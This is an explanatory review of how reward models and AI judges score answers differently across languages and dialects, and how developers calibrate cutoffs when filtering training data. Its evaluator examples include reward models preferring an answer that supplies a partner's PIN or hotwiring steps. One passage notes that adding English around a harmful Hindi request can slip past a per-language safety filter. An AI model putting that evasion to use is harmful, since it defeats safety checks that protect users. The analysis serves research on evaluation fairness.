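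For each evaluator and category, the researchers then used the median score as a single cutoff for all languages. If scores did not differ between languages, about half of the answers in each language would pass. For the reward models, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest acceptance rates was 43 percentage points on harder chat, 37 on safety, 34 on ordinary chat and 20 on reasoning. These figures appear to be averages over the four models, so the gap for a single model can be wider.

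On safety, for example, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. One question was why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred answer challenged the premise and the rejected answer accepted it. The model ranked the two correctly in both languages, but the rejected answer scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so it passed the cutoff only in Ukrainian.

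Zhou and colleagues emphasise that such gaps can occur where pairwise accuracy is above 90%. But only one of the eight evaluators averaged more than 90% on the chat and safety pairs. The other seven averaged between 80% and 89%, so they also misranked a fair number of pairs.

Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1-mini's acceptance gaps were 20 points on safety and 14 on harder chat, and Qwen3-32B's were 33 and 30. In all four tests, Hindi and Hebrew were among the three highest-scoring languages, and English was among the three lowest. The paper presents these results as evidence that the problem persists in frontier models, but both of the newly added judges date from 2025, and Qwen3-32B is smaller than two of the original judges. The results do not show whether the strongest models of late 2026 have the same bias.

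All 23 languages have a moderate or large amount of digital text, so the trend may not hold for languages with very little. The two papers also disagree about how M-RewardBench was translated. Zhou and colleagues say professional human translators did the work, while Zhang and colleagues say it was machine translated. Machine translation could have softened the flaws that made one answer worse than the other, which might raise scores in some languages.

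The researchers translated the judges' rubric into each language, which could also explain part of the judges' pattern. The reward models received no rubric, so the translation cannot explain their results.

### Uncertainty as a possible cause

Language models generally perform worse in lower-resource languages, so it is surprising that they give higher scores there. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an evaluator is more generous when it is less certain what a good answer looks like. To test this, they calculated how surprising each answer was to the language model underlying each reward model:

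surprise = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + …],

where P(t₁) is the probability that the model gave to the answer's first token, and so on. Averaged by language, surprise and reward score had a rank correlation of 0.81. Scores also rose with three measures that don't use token probabilities, such as the disagreement between repeated judgments of the same answer. Across languages, those correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.73.

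Uncertainty cannot explain the whole difference. In 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, the language still helped predict the score after the researchers controlled for surprise. Within a single language, three of the four reward models tended to give more surprising chat answers lower scores rather than higher ones.

The measure of surprise also depends on the number of tokens. For the one model with detailed figures, the average total was 3,603 in English and 9,441 in Hebrew, but the average per token was almost the same, at 33.5 and 34.0. Nearly all of the difference in the totals arose because the software splits Hebrew text into more tokens. The correlation could therefore mean that reward models favour answers with more tokens, regardless of uncertainty. The averages per token are also implausibly high. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens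 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary would average only about 12, which suggests an error in the calculation. The other three measures do not depend on this calculation, so uncertainty remains a plausible but unproven cause.

### More data, less strictly checked

With these evaluators, a global threshold can give a lower-resource language more data while checking that data less strictly. If Skywork-LLaMA-8B's acceptance rates held for 1,000 safety answers in each language, a developer would keep 230 in English and 670 in Ukrainian. RewardBench labels all of these answers as worse than an available alternative, so the higher retention rate for Ukrainian would mean more errors, even though it might look like favourable treatment. Some of the answers are harmful, while others may be needless refusals of requests that only sound dangerous. Training on either kind could teach a model the wrong behaviour,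 and a developer with few Ukrainian-speaking reviewers is less likely to notice.

Since the researchers scored only rejected answers, the results do not show whether good answers receive the same boost. Suppose the reward model gives good answers an average of 2 and bad ones −2 in English, but 1.5 and −0.5 in another language, where it distinguishes them less sharply. Someone who scored only the bad answers would conclude that the model adds 1.5 points in that language. Subtracting 1.5 from every score there would bring the bad answers level with English but lower the good answers to 0, two points below their English equivalents.

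Comparisons with people provide some evidence of a general offset. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues that compared AI judges with 20,000 judgments by native speakers and found that the AI judges systematically inflated scores.

### When the ranking is wrong

Evaluators can also rank answers less accurately in some dialects and languages. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language. They used rules to change the grammar and spelling of the requests and answers in 1,843 RewardBench items to match the dialect. Speakers of the dialect had checked these rules in earlier studies. All 17 models were less accurate on the rewritten items, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

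In one item, a user asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. One of the reward models gave the higher score to a refusal when the request was in mainstream English, but to an answer that supplied a PIN when the request was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models scored the mainstream versions of the answers higher on average. Results were mixed for 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly tweets in African American Language with mainstream paraphrases. Six models scored the mainstream texts significantly higher, while nine significantly favored the African American Language texts. The rules may have produced unnatural wording that lowered the scores in the first comparison. In earlier tests, speakers rated the output of the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because they lacked the request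 that a reward model normally receives with an answer.

These results are therefore weak evidence of a general preference for mainstream English. The evidence of lower accuracy is stronger, but it all comes from rewritten text, so unnatural wording could account for part of the 4-point gap. The models also tended to favour mainstream English replies to requests in African American Language. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring replies could end up with a dataset in which people write in the dialect but the model seldom replies in it.

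Ranking errors may be worse in languages with very little text. Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tested Skywork-LLaMA-8B, the reward model from the Ukrainian example, on a request to learn how to hotwire a car. They translated the request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer into Hindi and Bodo, a language of northeast India. The model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the unsafe answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one). Across more examples, the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped heavily in Bodo but were clearly separated in the other two languages. Poor translation may have contributed, but either way the scores are unreliable for selecting translated Bodo data.

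A reward model can give high scores to answers in a language and also rank those answers poorly. In Zhou and colleagues' chat test, a reward model called URM gave Hebrew answers some of its highest scores, yet it ranked only 56% of Hebrew pairs correctly, compared with 97% in English and the 50% expected from random guessing.

Calibration can correct an offset in the scores but not a wrong ranking. Adding a constant to every Bodo score leaves the unsafe answer 1.19 points ahead, and any other adjustment that preserves the order of the scores also leaves it ahead. Because the unsafe answer scores higher, no cutoff can keep only the safe one. A cutoff of −3 keeps only the unsafe answer, −4 keeps both, and −2 keeps neither.

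Developers have to change the evaluator to fix its rankings. RELIC, a method from Ghosal and colleagues, adds graded examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi, to the reward model's input. It chooses examples that help the model distinguish good answers from bad ones. With a smaller reward model, this improved accuracy in Bodo by about 13%. The method still requires some answers in the target language that people have labelled good or bad.

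Another option is to train a judge in the language. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) compared judges for English, Spanish and Basque. On Basque, the average correlation with reference grades was 0.57 for untrained judges, 0.72 for judges trained on Basque, and 0.77 for judges trained on all three languages. The combined training lowered the correlation on English from 0.84 to 0.79. Judges also did better when the rubric stayed in English. But GPT-4o wrote the test answers to match each grade, so these figures do not measure agreement with Basque speakers.

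### Separate cutoffs for each language

When the ranking is sound, a developer can estimate each language's offset and move the cutoff by the same amount. Zhou and colleagues calculate the offset as

b_ℓ = μ_ℓ − μ,

where μ_ℓ is the average score in language ℓ and μ is the average over all languages. The cutoff for the language is then

T_ℓ = T + b_ℓ,

where T is the original global threshold. Subtracting b_ℓ from every score and keeping the old cutoff has the same effect. The table shows the acceptance gap between languages for the reward models, in percentage points.

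| Category | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Harder chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

The correction removed most of the gap. It would probably do slightly less well on new data, because the researchers seem to have calculated and tested the offsets on the same answers.

Some of the remaining gap arose because scores varied more in some languages than in others. After the correction, the standard deviation was 5.92 in English and 4.69 in Persian, so a strict cutoff would still tend to keep a larger share of the English answers. The developer could correct for this by dividing each adjusted score by the standard deviation for its language.

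That would still leave differences between individual answers. On average, 18.8% of the variation in the corrected scores arose because a particular answer did unusually well or badly in a particular language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found similar inconsistency when five AI judges assessed the same correct answers in up to 25 languages. The average kappa for agreement between languages was only about 0.3, and agreement was lower for grades from 1 to 5 than for yes-or-no verdicts.

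Kappa can make such judges seem less consistent than they are, because it is often low when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one set of questions, GPT-3.5 correctly accepted 97.7% of the answers but had a kappa of 0.14. Those two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. The study used only correct answers, so it does not show how consistently the judges would reject wrong ones.

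### Mean and quantile calibration

Zhou and colleagues could treat the difference in average scores as an offset only because every language had the same answers. A developer whose data differs between languages can build a similar reference set by translating a few hundred answers of known quality. The developer can then score them in each language and use the offsets to correct scores on the real data. The reference set should include both good and bad answers, in case the offset differs between them.

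Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, used translated text for a related purpose. During reinforcement learning, their model answers each question in several languages, and a scorer measures how similar each answer is to a reference answer. Answers in the reference's own language tend to score higher, so the researchers compared two corrections. Mean calibration changes a score *s* to

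r = s − λ(μ_ij − μ_ref).

Here μ_ij is the average similarity between equivalent texts in languages *i* and *j*, μ_ref is the average over all language pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, the correction works like a separate cutoff for each language pair. The researchers estimated μ_ij from 30 translations per pair.

Quantile calibration instead replaces a score with its rank among reference scores for the same language pair:

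r = Q_ij(s),

where Q_ij(s) is the share of those reference scores that are no higher than *s*. It corrects for differences in spread and shape as well as in the average, but it needs enough examples to estimate the whole distribution. A developer who keeps everything above 0.9 on this scale is applying a quantile threshold, but with ranks from the reference set instead of the data being filtered. If the reference sets are equally good in both languages, a language with better data can keep a larger share of it.

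In one example, a Korean answer had a raw similarity of 0.937 to a Korean reference, and a Chinese answer had 0.934. Mean calibration changed the scores to 0.905 and 0.926, which put the Chinese answer ahead. This may not have been an improvement, because the Korean answer seems at least as close to the reference in the shortened versions that the paper prints.

Guo and colleagues trained a small Qwen model that had an average benchmark score of 28.64 before training. It scored 30.42 after training that compared answers only in the language of the question. Multilingual training raised the score to 32.15 with mean calibration and 31.92 with quantile calibration, so the choice of calibration method made little difference. The researchers do not report a multilingual run without calibration, so the improvement over single-language comparison could have come from using several languages rather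 than from calibration.

### Double-centering several judges

Developers who score the same answers with several judges can estimate part of the offset without human labels. Mahmood and colleagues use a standard statistical method called double-centering. For judge *b* in language ℓ, the correction is

β(ℓ, b) = S(ℓ, b) − S(·, b) − S(ℓ, ·) + S(·, ·),

where S(ℓ, b) is the judge's average score in that language and a dot means an average over all languages or all judges. The developer subtracts β(ℓ, b) from the judge's scores in that language.

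Suppose two judges score the same answers in English and Hindi. Judge A averages 60 in English and 80 in Hindi, and Judge B averages 60 and 70.

| | English before | Hindi before | English after | Hindi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 80 | 62.5 | 77.5 |
| Judge B | 60 | 70 | 57.5 | 72.5 |

The correction for Judge A in Hindi is 80 − 70 − 75 + 67.5 = 2.5. After correction, A scores 5 points higher than B in both languages, but both judges still score Hindi answers 15 points higher than English ones. Mahmood and colleagues point out that the method cannot detect a shift that all judges share. If every judge scored lower-resource languages too high, the correction would not remove that bias. The method is useful when one judge differs from the rest. For example, among six judges that graded software tasks out of 100, GPT-4o's estimated deviation from the expected score was +11.8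 in English and −20.6 in Spanish.

The method made the ranking of judges by the scores they gave much more consistent across languages. On software tasks that the researchers had not used to calculate the corrections, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.65 to 0.90. A large increase was likely, because the correction forces the judges into the same order in every language on the data used to calculate it.

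On M-RewardBench, the researchers averaged the scores of five judges and checked whether the answer humans preferred scored higher. Agreement with the human preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after double-centering. This increase is hard to explain because the corrections in each language add up to zero across the judges, so they should leave the average unchanged. Tiny rounding errors may have broken exact ties, which the researchers had counted as disagreements. Until there is a better explanation, the increase is weak evidence that double-centering makes judges more accurate.

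### Mixed-language text and the need for labels

A developer has to know the language of an example to choose the right cutoff. Zhou and colleagues show how identifying the language can fail when an AI system filters requests or answers during use. They set separate cutoffs for Skywork-LLaMA-8B, −22.06 for English and −13.45 for Hindi, so that half of the safety examples passed in each language. They then put English wording around Hindi content, and a common language identifier labelled 44% of the mixed examples as English. With the English cutoff, 75% of the mixed text passed. An attacker could exploit this by adding English to a harmful Hindi request.

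This objection is less serious for data that developers select before training. Developers often know the language because they commissioned the examples or told a model which language to use. They also have time to check doubtful cases, and most contributors have no reason to trick the filter. Public submissions and logs of real conversations are riskier, since anyone can add text to them.

Separate cutoffs can work much better than a single one even if some examples are assigned to the wrong language. Suppose Hindi and English examples are equally common, half of each should pass, and scores have a standard deviation of 5 around the two cutoffs above. A single cutoff halfway between them would accept about 80% of Hindi examples and 20% of English ones. With separate cutoffs and 5% of each language's examples labelled as the other, the acceptance rates would be about 52% and 48%. Labelling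 errors matter more if they are concentrated in one kind of text, such as the everyday writing of bilingual people.

Mixed text may also need its own cutoff. An example that scores −18 passes as English and fails as Hindi, and neither result is clearly right for a sentence that uses both. Applying the stricter cutoff to all uncertain cases would remove more bad examples but could discard much of the good mixed-language data. If there are only a few hundred mixed examples, bilingual reviewers could read them all. For a larger dataset, they could grade a sample and use it to set a cutoff for that mixture.

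Dialects present a harder labelling problem, because the automatic dialect labels that researchers have used on web pages are often wrong.

Developers can do without labels by comparing only answers to the same request in the same language or mixture, because any offset those answers share cancels out. The highest-scoring answer may still be bad, and this method cannot help if the evaluator ranks the answers wrongly.

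## AlpaGasus: one quality cutoff for instruction data

In early 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instruction examples with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model. Some of the answers were wrong, irrelevant or blank. Later that year, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade every example, then trained models on the highest-scoring ones.

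The researchers had ChatGPT score each instruction and its response from 0 to 5 for accuracy. They kept every example that scored at least 4.5, whatever its subject. This left 9,229 examples, or 17.75% of the total.

ChatGPT scored in steps of half a point, so a small change in the cutoff had a large effect. A cutoff of 4.0 kept about 39,000 examples, of which about 30,000, more than half of the dataset, scored exactly 4.0. Many of these may have been accurate. ChatGPT gave 4.0 to a clear comparison of commercial and investment banks because it could have been more detailed, but gave 5.0 to a two-word translation of "Bonne chance". The cutoff may therefore have favoured questions with one short answer over questions whose answers could always include more detail.

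### Overall gains and the drop on MMLU

Chen and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the filtered examples and compared them with the same models trained on all of Alpaca. GPT-4 judged the models' answers to 730 requests from four test sets and favoured the filtered models on all four. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter models on 160 requests. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes on the filtered examples and 80 minutes on all of Alpaca.

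Results on standard benchmarks were less even. The table also shows models trained on 9,229 randomly chosen examples.

| Benchmark | 7B random | 7B filtered | 7B full | 13B random | 13B filtered | 13B full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 31.89 | 33.76 | 33.01 | 38.60 | 38.92 | 38.67 |
| DROP (reading) | 25.88 | 26.03 | 25.87 | 33.40 | 34.40 | 33.84 |
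| HumanEval (coding) | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |

On MMLU, the filtered models scored about 2 points lower than the models trained on everything, but higher than those trained on random examples. The drop therefore seems to come from having fewer examples, not from a bad choice of which to keep. The same cutoff kept 2,996 of the 15,000 human-written examples in the Dolly dataset, yet the larger model's MMLU score rose from 46.13 to 46.92.

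### The evidence on coding and mathematics

One of the test sets has 218 requests in 29 skill categories. The smaller filtered model did at least as well as the full-data model on 22 skills and worse on the other seven, including coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted the Alpaca examples that mentioned Python, Java, C++ or C#. The cutoff reduced these from 718 to 85, a loss of 88.16%, compared with 82.25% for all examples. They concluded that this had weakened the model's coding and that developers should keep training data balanced across categories.

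The difference in removal rates is too large to be due to chance. If coding examples had been kept at the average rate, about 127 would have survived, give or take 10. The ratio of the two retention rates is 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule from employment law.

But the higher removal rate for coding accounts for few of the lost examples. The cutoff removed 633 coding examples, about 42 more than it would have removed at the average rate. The random selection would have contained about 127 coding examples, yet models trained on it scored no better on HumanEval than models trained on the filtered data. HumanEval has only 164 problems, however, which is too few to detect a small loss in coding. The test by skill is also weak evidence, because it has an average of only seven or eight requests per skill.

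The paper gives no removal rate for mathematics. It shows one problem that the larger filtered model solved and the model trained on random examples got wrong. It also reports that the filtered model trailed stronger chatbots in mathematics, which would probably have been true without the filter. The experiment therefore shows that one cutoff removed coding examples at a higher rate than average, but not that this made the model worse at coding. It does not show a domain effect in mathematics.

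### Hard to judge or badly answered

Coding may have lost more examples because text-davinci-003 wrote worse code, or because code was harder for ChatGPT to judge. A grader that cannot tell whether an answer is right may give it a cautious score. ChatGPT gave 2.5 to the response "No output required" to a request for a poster, and explained that this score was halfway between inaccurate and accurate. That example deserved removal, but a grader that cannot tell whether a program runs could similarly give a good program 4.0, and a cutoff of 4.5 would reject it.

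The table shows how both causes could produce nearly the same retention rate. Each column starts with 1,000 examples. The grader passes 2.5% of bad examples in every column. It passes 80% of good examples, but only 50% where the code is hard to judge.

| | General | Coding, hard to judge | Coding, worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples at the start | 200 | 200 | 125 |
| Good examples kept | 160 | 100 | 100 |
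| Bad examples kept | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Total kept | 180 | 120 | 122 |
| Good examples rejected | 40 | 100 | 25 |

Telling the two causes apart requires checking the rejected examples, for instance by running the code. Chen and colleagues did not report such a check, so their removal rates fit either explanation. Uncertainty can also raise scores, as it may have for the AI judges that Zhou and colleagues tested in 23 languages.

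If the code is merely hard to judge, a lower cutoff for coding would recover some good examples. But scores come in half-point steps, and the next cutoff down, 4.0, let through three quarters of Alpaca, so a grader better suited to code would help more.

### A separate scorer for each kind of task

Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025), in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, tried this on a pool of 707,000 instruction examples from eight datasets. A small classifier first sorts the examples into seven types: mathematics, coding, text generation, reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extracting information from a passage. The method for scoring quality then depends on the type:

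- For mathematics, a model checks each step of the solution, and the example gets the score of its worst step.
- For coding, a model reviews the program and rewrites it. The score is higher when the rewrite changes fewer lines, and it is halved if the reviewer considers the original incorrect.
- For generation and brainstorming, the score depends on how many of the user's constraints the answer follows, such as a word limit.
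- The other three types share a general-purpose quality scorer.

These scorers use different scales, so the researchers convert each score *q* to

q′ = (q − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁),

where q₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that scorer's results. If mathematics scores run from 0.2 to 0.9 and coding scores from 0.1 to 0.6, a mathematics score of 0.55 and a coding score of 0.35 both become 0.5. This is a form of per-group calibration, and it assumes that the best and worst examples are about equally good in each group.

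The researchers multiply the result by an estimate of the example's difficulty. They then give each task type a fixed number of places. Within each type, they divide the examples into as many clusters of similar requests as there are places, and take the best example from each cluster. If that example scores too low, they skip the cluster and fill its place with the highest-scoring example left over.

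Mirza and colleagues used this method to select 100,000 examples, on which they trained five models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over the five models and 13 benchmarks, the method beat random selection, longest-answer selection, and Deita, an earlier method that uses the same quality scorer for all tasks. It also beat training on all 707,000 examples, although two models did better with the full data. One model did better with 50,000 selected examples than with all 707,000.

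The full method also beat a version that used the same scores without quotas or clusters, which suggests that spreading the selection across tasks and topics helped. But the researchers did not test quotas with a single quality scorer, so the experiment does not show how much the separate scorers contributed. Even these specialised scorers make many mistakes. For example, the coding reviewer correctly judged 70% of the programs in a test set.

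Quotas also need enough good examples to fill them. In another test, the researchers used their method to select 25,000 examples from a pool of 366,000, nearly all of which belonged to two task types. The selected set was much more balanced than the pool, but the model trained on it did no better than one trained on a random selection. This may be because the method had to fill the quotas for scarce task types from only a few examples. The researchers caution that they tested only one such imbalance.

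### Quality and diversity in 18 languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M-DaQ*, applied a related idea to a version of Alpaca in 18 languages. They trained a quality scorer on about 2,300 examples per language, each pairing an original answer with an expert's improved version. M-DaQ ranks the examples by quality and takes the best ones. It then continues down the ranking, adding an example only if the selection does not yet cover its cluster. For every six examples chosen for quality alone, it adds one for diversity.

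The algorithm reserves no places for particular languages. If a developer runs it on all languages together, one ranking decides six sevenths of the selection, so a score offset between languages would still matter. Training the scorer in every language does not guarantee comparable scores. The training penalty for each pair of answers is

max(d_good − d_bad + ε, 0),

where d_good and d_bad measure how far the scorer places each answer from the instruction, and ε is a required margin. As with reward models, adding the same amount to both scores in one language changes nothing in training.

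The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on M-DaQ's selection and compared it with the same model trained on unfiltered Alpaca. With an AI judge, M-DaQ's win rate across the 18 languages averaged between 60% and 63% on three tests, counting ties as wins. Two equally good models that tied on 20% of requests would each have a 60% win rate, so these figures alone do not show much improvement.

Human experts in six languages gave higher average win rates, from 78% to 85%, and noted more culturally appropriate wording. Rates for individual tests ranged from 58% in Greek to 94% in Korean. Zhao and colleagues also report that gains, as scored by the AI judge, were larger in lower-resource languages such as Tagalog and Malay than in Dutch and Polish. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of filtering out bad answers, because no version selected for quality alone.

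The results also depended on how many examples the researchers selected. In eight languages, selecting 10,000 examples gave worse results on average than using all 52,000 unfiltered ones: the win rate was 10.1% lower than with 1,000 selected examples, compared with 6.2% lower for the unfiltered set.

### Selecting examples typical of their language

LangGPS, a method from Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LangGPS*, selects within each language, but by how clearly an example belongs to its language instead of by quality. The researchers ran each example through the model they planned to train and recorded its internal representation, a list of numbers that they treated as a point in space. They then calculated

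s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where *a* is the example's average distance from the other examples in its language, and *b* is its average distance from those in the nearest other language. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the score is 0.6. If the example lies closer to the other language, the score is negative.

LangGPS uses a quantile threshold, keeping the highest-scoring 20% of examples in each language. An existing selection method then chooses the final examples from these. Only the first step guarantees equal treatment, because the second may still favour some languages.

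The researchers tested LangGPS on 97,696 examples in 31 languages from Aya, a multilingual instruction dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1%, 3% or 5% of the data and averaged the results. The 1% subsets averaged only about 32 examples per language. The table shows the average change across six benchmarks relative to training on the full dataset. The LESS method chooses examples similar to the test tasks.

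| Model and final selection method | Without LangGPS | With LangGPS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, random | −6.44% | −2.21% |
| Llama, LESS | +4.90% | +6.37% |
| Qwen, random | +4.18% | +4.33% |

LangGPS raised the average score in all eight combinations of model and method that Ye and colleagues tried. The gains tended to be larger for low-resource languages. The largest improvement was for Llama with random selection, but much of it came from one benchmark, which tests whether a model can choose the right ending for a story. Accuracy on that benchmark rose by 9.2 points, while scores on the other five rose by no more than 1.3 points.

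An example can score low without being bad. Text that mixes two languages would probably lie between them and score poorly. In a separate translation test, Ye and colleagues found that low-scoring examples sometimes did less harm than high-scoring ones, perhaps because the low-scoring ones help a model connect languages. Developers who want a model to handle mixed-language requests would need to keep this filter from removing mixed-language examples.

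### Filtering preference data by task

The same problems arise with preference comparisons. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (November 2025) examined five open preference datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They used a language model to label each request's task, difficulty, quality and language, and a reward model to score both answers. In the four datasets not limited to code, the reward model's scores matched the recorded preference in only 70–80% of pairs.

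The researchers combined the datasets into UltraMix. They kept a pair if its request was good or excellent and not very easy, and if the reward model also scored the preferred answer higher. They then required the preferred answer to score above the 25th percentile of its dataset, or above the 80th for the code dataset, so that code would not dominate. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO.

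This first version was slightly better than TuluDPO on average but worse at coding and at following precise instructions. Djuhera and colleagues blamed these weaknesses on a change in the mix of tasks. By their count, reasoning made up 19.0% of TuluDPO but 5.8% of the new mixture, and requests for information fell from 48.6% to 28.5%. They added 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding. They then added 3,000 pairs on reasoning and information seeking, accepting requests of average quality if the preferred answers scored above the 70th percentile.

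The final 190,000 pairs outperformed TuluDPO on all eight models tested. Across 14 benchmarks, the average rose from 53.96 to 56.04 for a Llama model and from 59.56 to 62.05 for a Qwen model. The last 3,000 pairs raised the Llama average by 0.68 points, which supports relaxing a quality rule for tasks where it has removed many examples.

The figures for the task mix are less reliable. The paper gives the share of information requests in TuluDPO as 48.6% in one place and 38% in another. Adding 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding should have raised their combined share from 42% to about 47%, but the paper reports a fall to 37%. The first filter may well have removed too many reasoning pairs, but it is impossible to tell from these figures how many.

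### Why a cutoff cannot supply missing languages

Djuhera and colleagues treated the mix of languages as having little impact and did not make it one of their main selection signals. Their benchmarks test English and programming, so a shortage of other languages could not have shown up in the scores.

Such shortages are common in alignment data. Zhao and colleagues note that only 3.01% of the instruction data for Meta's Llama 3 was multilingual, a share close to that in Olmo 3's preference data.

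Suppose a dataset has 270,000 preference pairs, 97% of them in English and the rest divided equally among 30 other languages, so that each of those languages has 270 pairs. The loosest possible cutoff would keep all 270, including any with the wrong answer marked as better. A developer could give every language an equal share by cutting English to 270 pairs, but this would leave only 8,370 pairs in total and add no pairs in the other languages.

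Accepting slightly worse requests could restore reasoning pairs to UltraMix because its source datasets still held thousands of rejected pairs. A language with 270 pairs has no such reserve, so its speakers would first have to write or check more.

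## Filters that select examples by difficulty

A difficulty score describes how well a particular model handles an example, whereas a quality grade, such as those ChatGPT gave the Alpaca examples, describes the example itself. An example can therefore be hard for one model and easy for another. Developers use difficulty scores to train on less data without losing much accuracy. Some discard the easiest examples, because the model has little left to learn from them. Others discard the hardest, which include many that are mislabelled or very unusual.

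### Why difficulty can follow group membership

One common difficulty score is the model's loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Another is EL2N, which measures the model's error across all possible answers:

EL2N = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + …].

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives to the first answer, and y₁ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If a model shown a truck gives 0.7 to "truck", 0.2 to "car" and 0.1 to "ship", the score is √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), or about 0.37. Researchers usually average the score over several points early in training. For language models, developers also measure difficulty by the share of attempts that succeed and the gap between the rewards of two answers.

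A model that has seen few examples from a group tends to make larger errors on that group, even when the examples are correct and clear. If a developer treats high difficulty as a sign of bad data, the group's examples will tend to look worse than they are. Discarding the hardest examples therefore tends to remove a larger share of the unfamiliar group than of other groups, while discarding the easiest tends to remove a smaller share.

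Developers have a good reason to discard hard examples when they can keep only a little data. In *Coverage-Centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), an image classifier trained on the hardest 10% of a dataset reached 34% accuracy, compared with 79% for one trained on a random 10%. Removing the very hardest images and sampling the rest across all levels of difficulty raised accuracy to 85.7%.

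### A controlled test with image classes

The dataset in that experiment, CIFAR-10, has ten classes of small photographs, such as trucks and frogs. Each image is labeled with its class, so researchers can count how many images a filter removes from each class. They can also make some classes rare, which produces a "long-tailed" dataset.

In *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed the 20% of images with the highest EL2N scores from a long-tailed CIFAR-10. The largest class kept 91% of its images and the smallest kept 58%. In their main experiments with the same model, the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. At that starting ratio, the same retention rates would reduce classes of 5,000 and 500 images to 4,550 and 290, raising the ratio to about 16 to 1.

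To correct this, the researchers set a separate retention rate for each class:

r_j = k × S_j / S.

The method keeps a share *k* × S_j / S of the images in class *j*, where *k* is the share of all images to keep, S_j is the average difficulty of the class, and S is the average over the whole dataset. Suppose one class has 900 images with an average difficulty of 0.2, and another has 100 with an average of 0.6. The overall average is 0.24. If the developer keeps 10% of the data, the method keeps 8.3% of the first class (75 images) and 25% of the second (25 images). Within each class, it keeps images from one continuous range of difficulty, and a quick statistical model chooses where the range ends.

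When a developer wants to keep more data, the formula can assign a class more images than it has. At *k* = 50%, the smaller class in this example would need to keep 125% of its images. The paper's mathematical argument for the formula is also unsound, because in its simplified model average accuracy would be highest if one class received the whole budget, so the support for the method comes from its experiments. The table shows accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10, where training on all the data gave 92.8%.

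| Selection method | 70% removed | 90% removed | 95% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.9% | 81.5% | 73.9% |
| Hardest images kept | 92.0% | 70.0% | 45.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 91.1% | 84.1% | 77.2% |
| Rate set by class difficulty | 92.2% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

At 95% removal, the new method beat the next best by 4.8 percentage points. At 70% removal, it had almost no advantage over keeping the hardest images. With a larger model and a 20-to-1 imbalance, an older method was better at 95% removal (98.0% against 96.1%). None of these comparisons includes a filter that drops the hardest images, so they do not measure how much the gap between 58% and 91% lowers accuracy. The test set has equal numbers of each class, which favors methods that protect rare classes.

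Letting retention rates differ among classes was a better correction than equalizing them. Zhang and colleagues tested their method both ways, and the version with unequal rates did better on four datasets, including long-tailed CIFAR-10. Even on the ordinary CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, forcing three existing methods to keep the same share of every class lowered their accuracy, apparently because some classes need more examples than others.

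### When keeping hard examples helps

A filter that keeps the hardest examples can favour a minority. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using ten datasets with known groups inside each class. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, and then fail on the few waterbirds shown against land.

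The researchers kept the classes balanced, selected 40% of each dataset, and measured the model's accuracy on the group where it was lowest. The table shows five of the ten datasets, with difficulty measured by EL2N.

| Dataset | What defines the groups | Random 40% | Hardest 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird and background | 58.2% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
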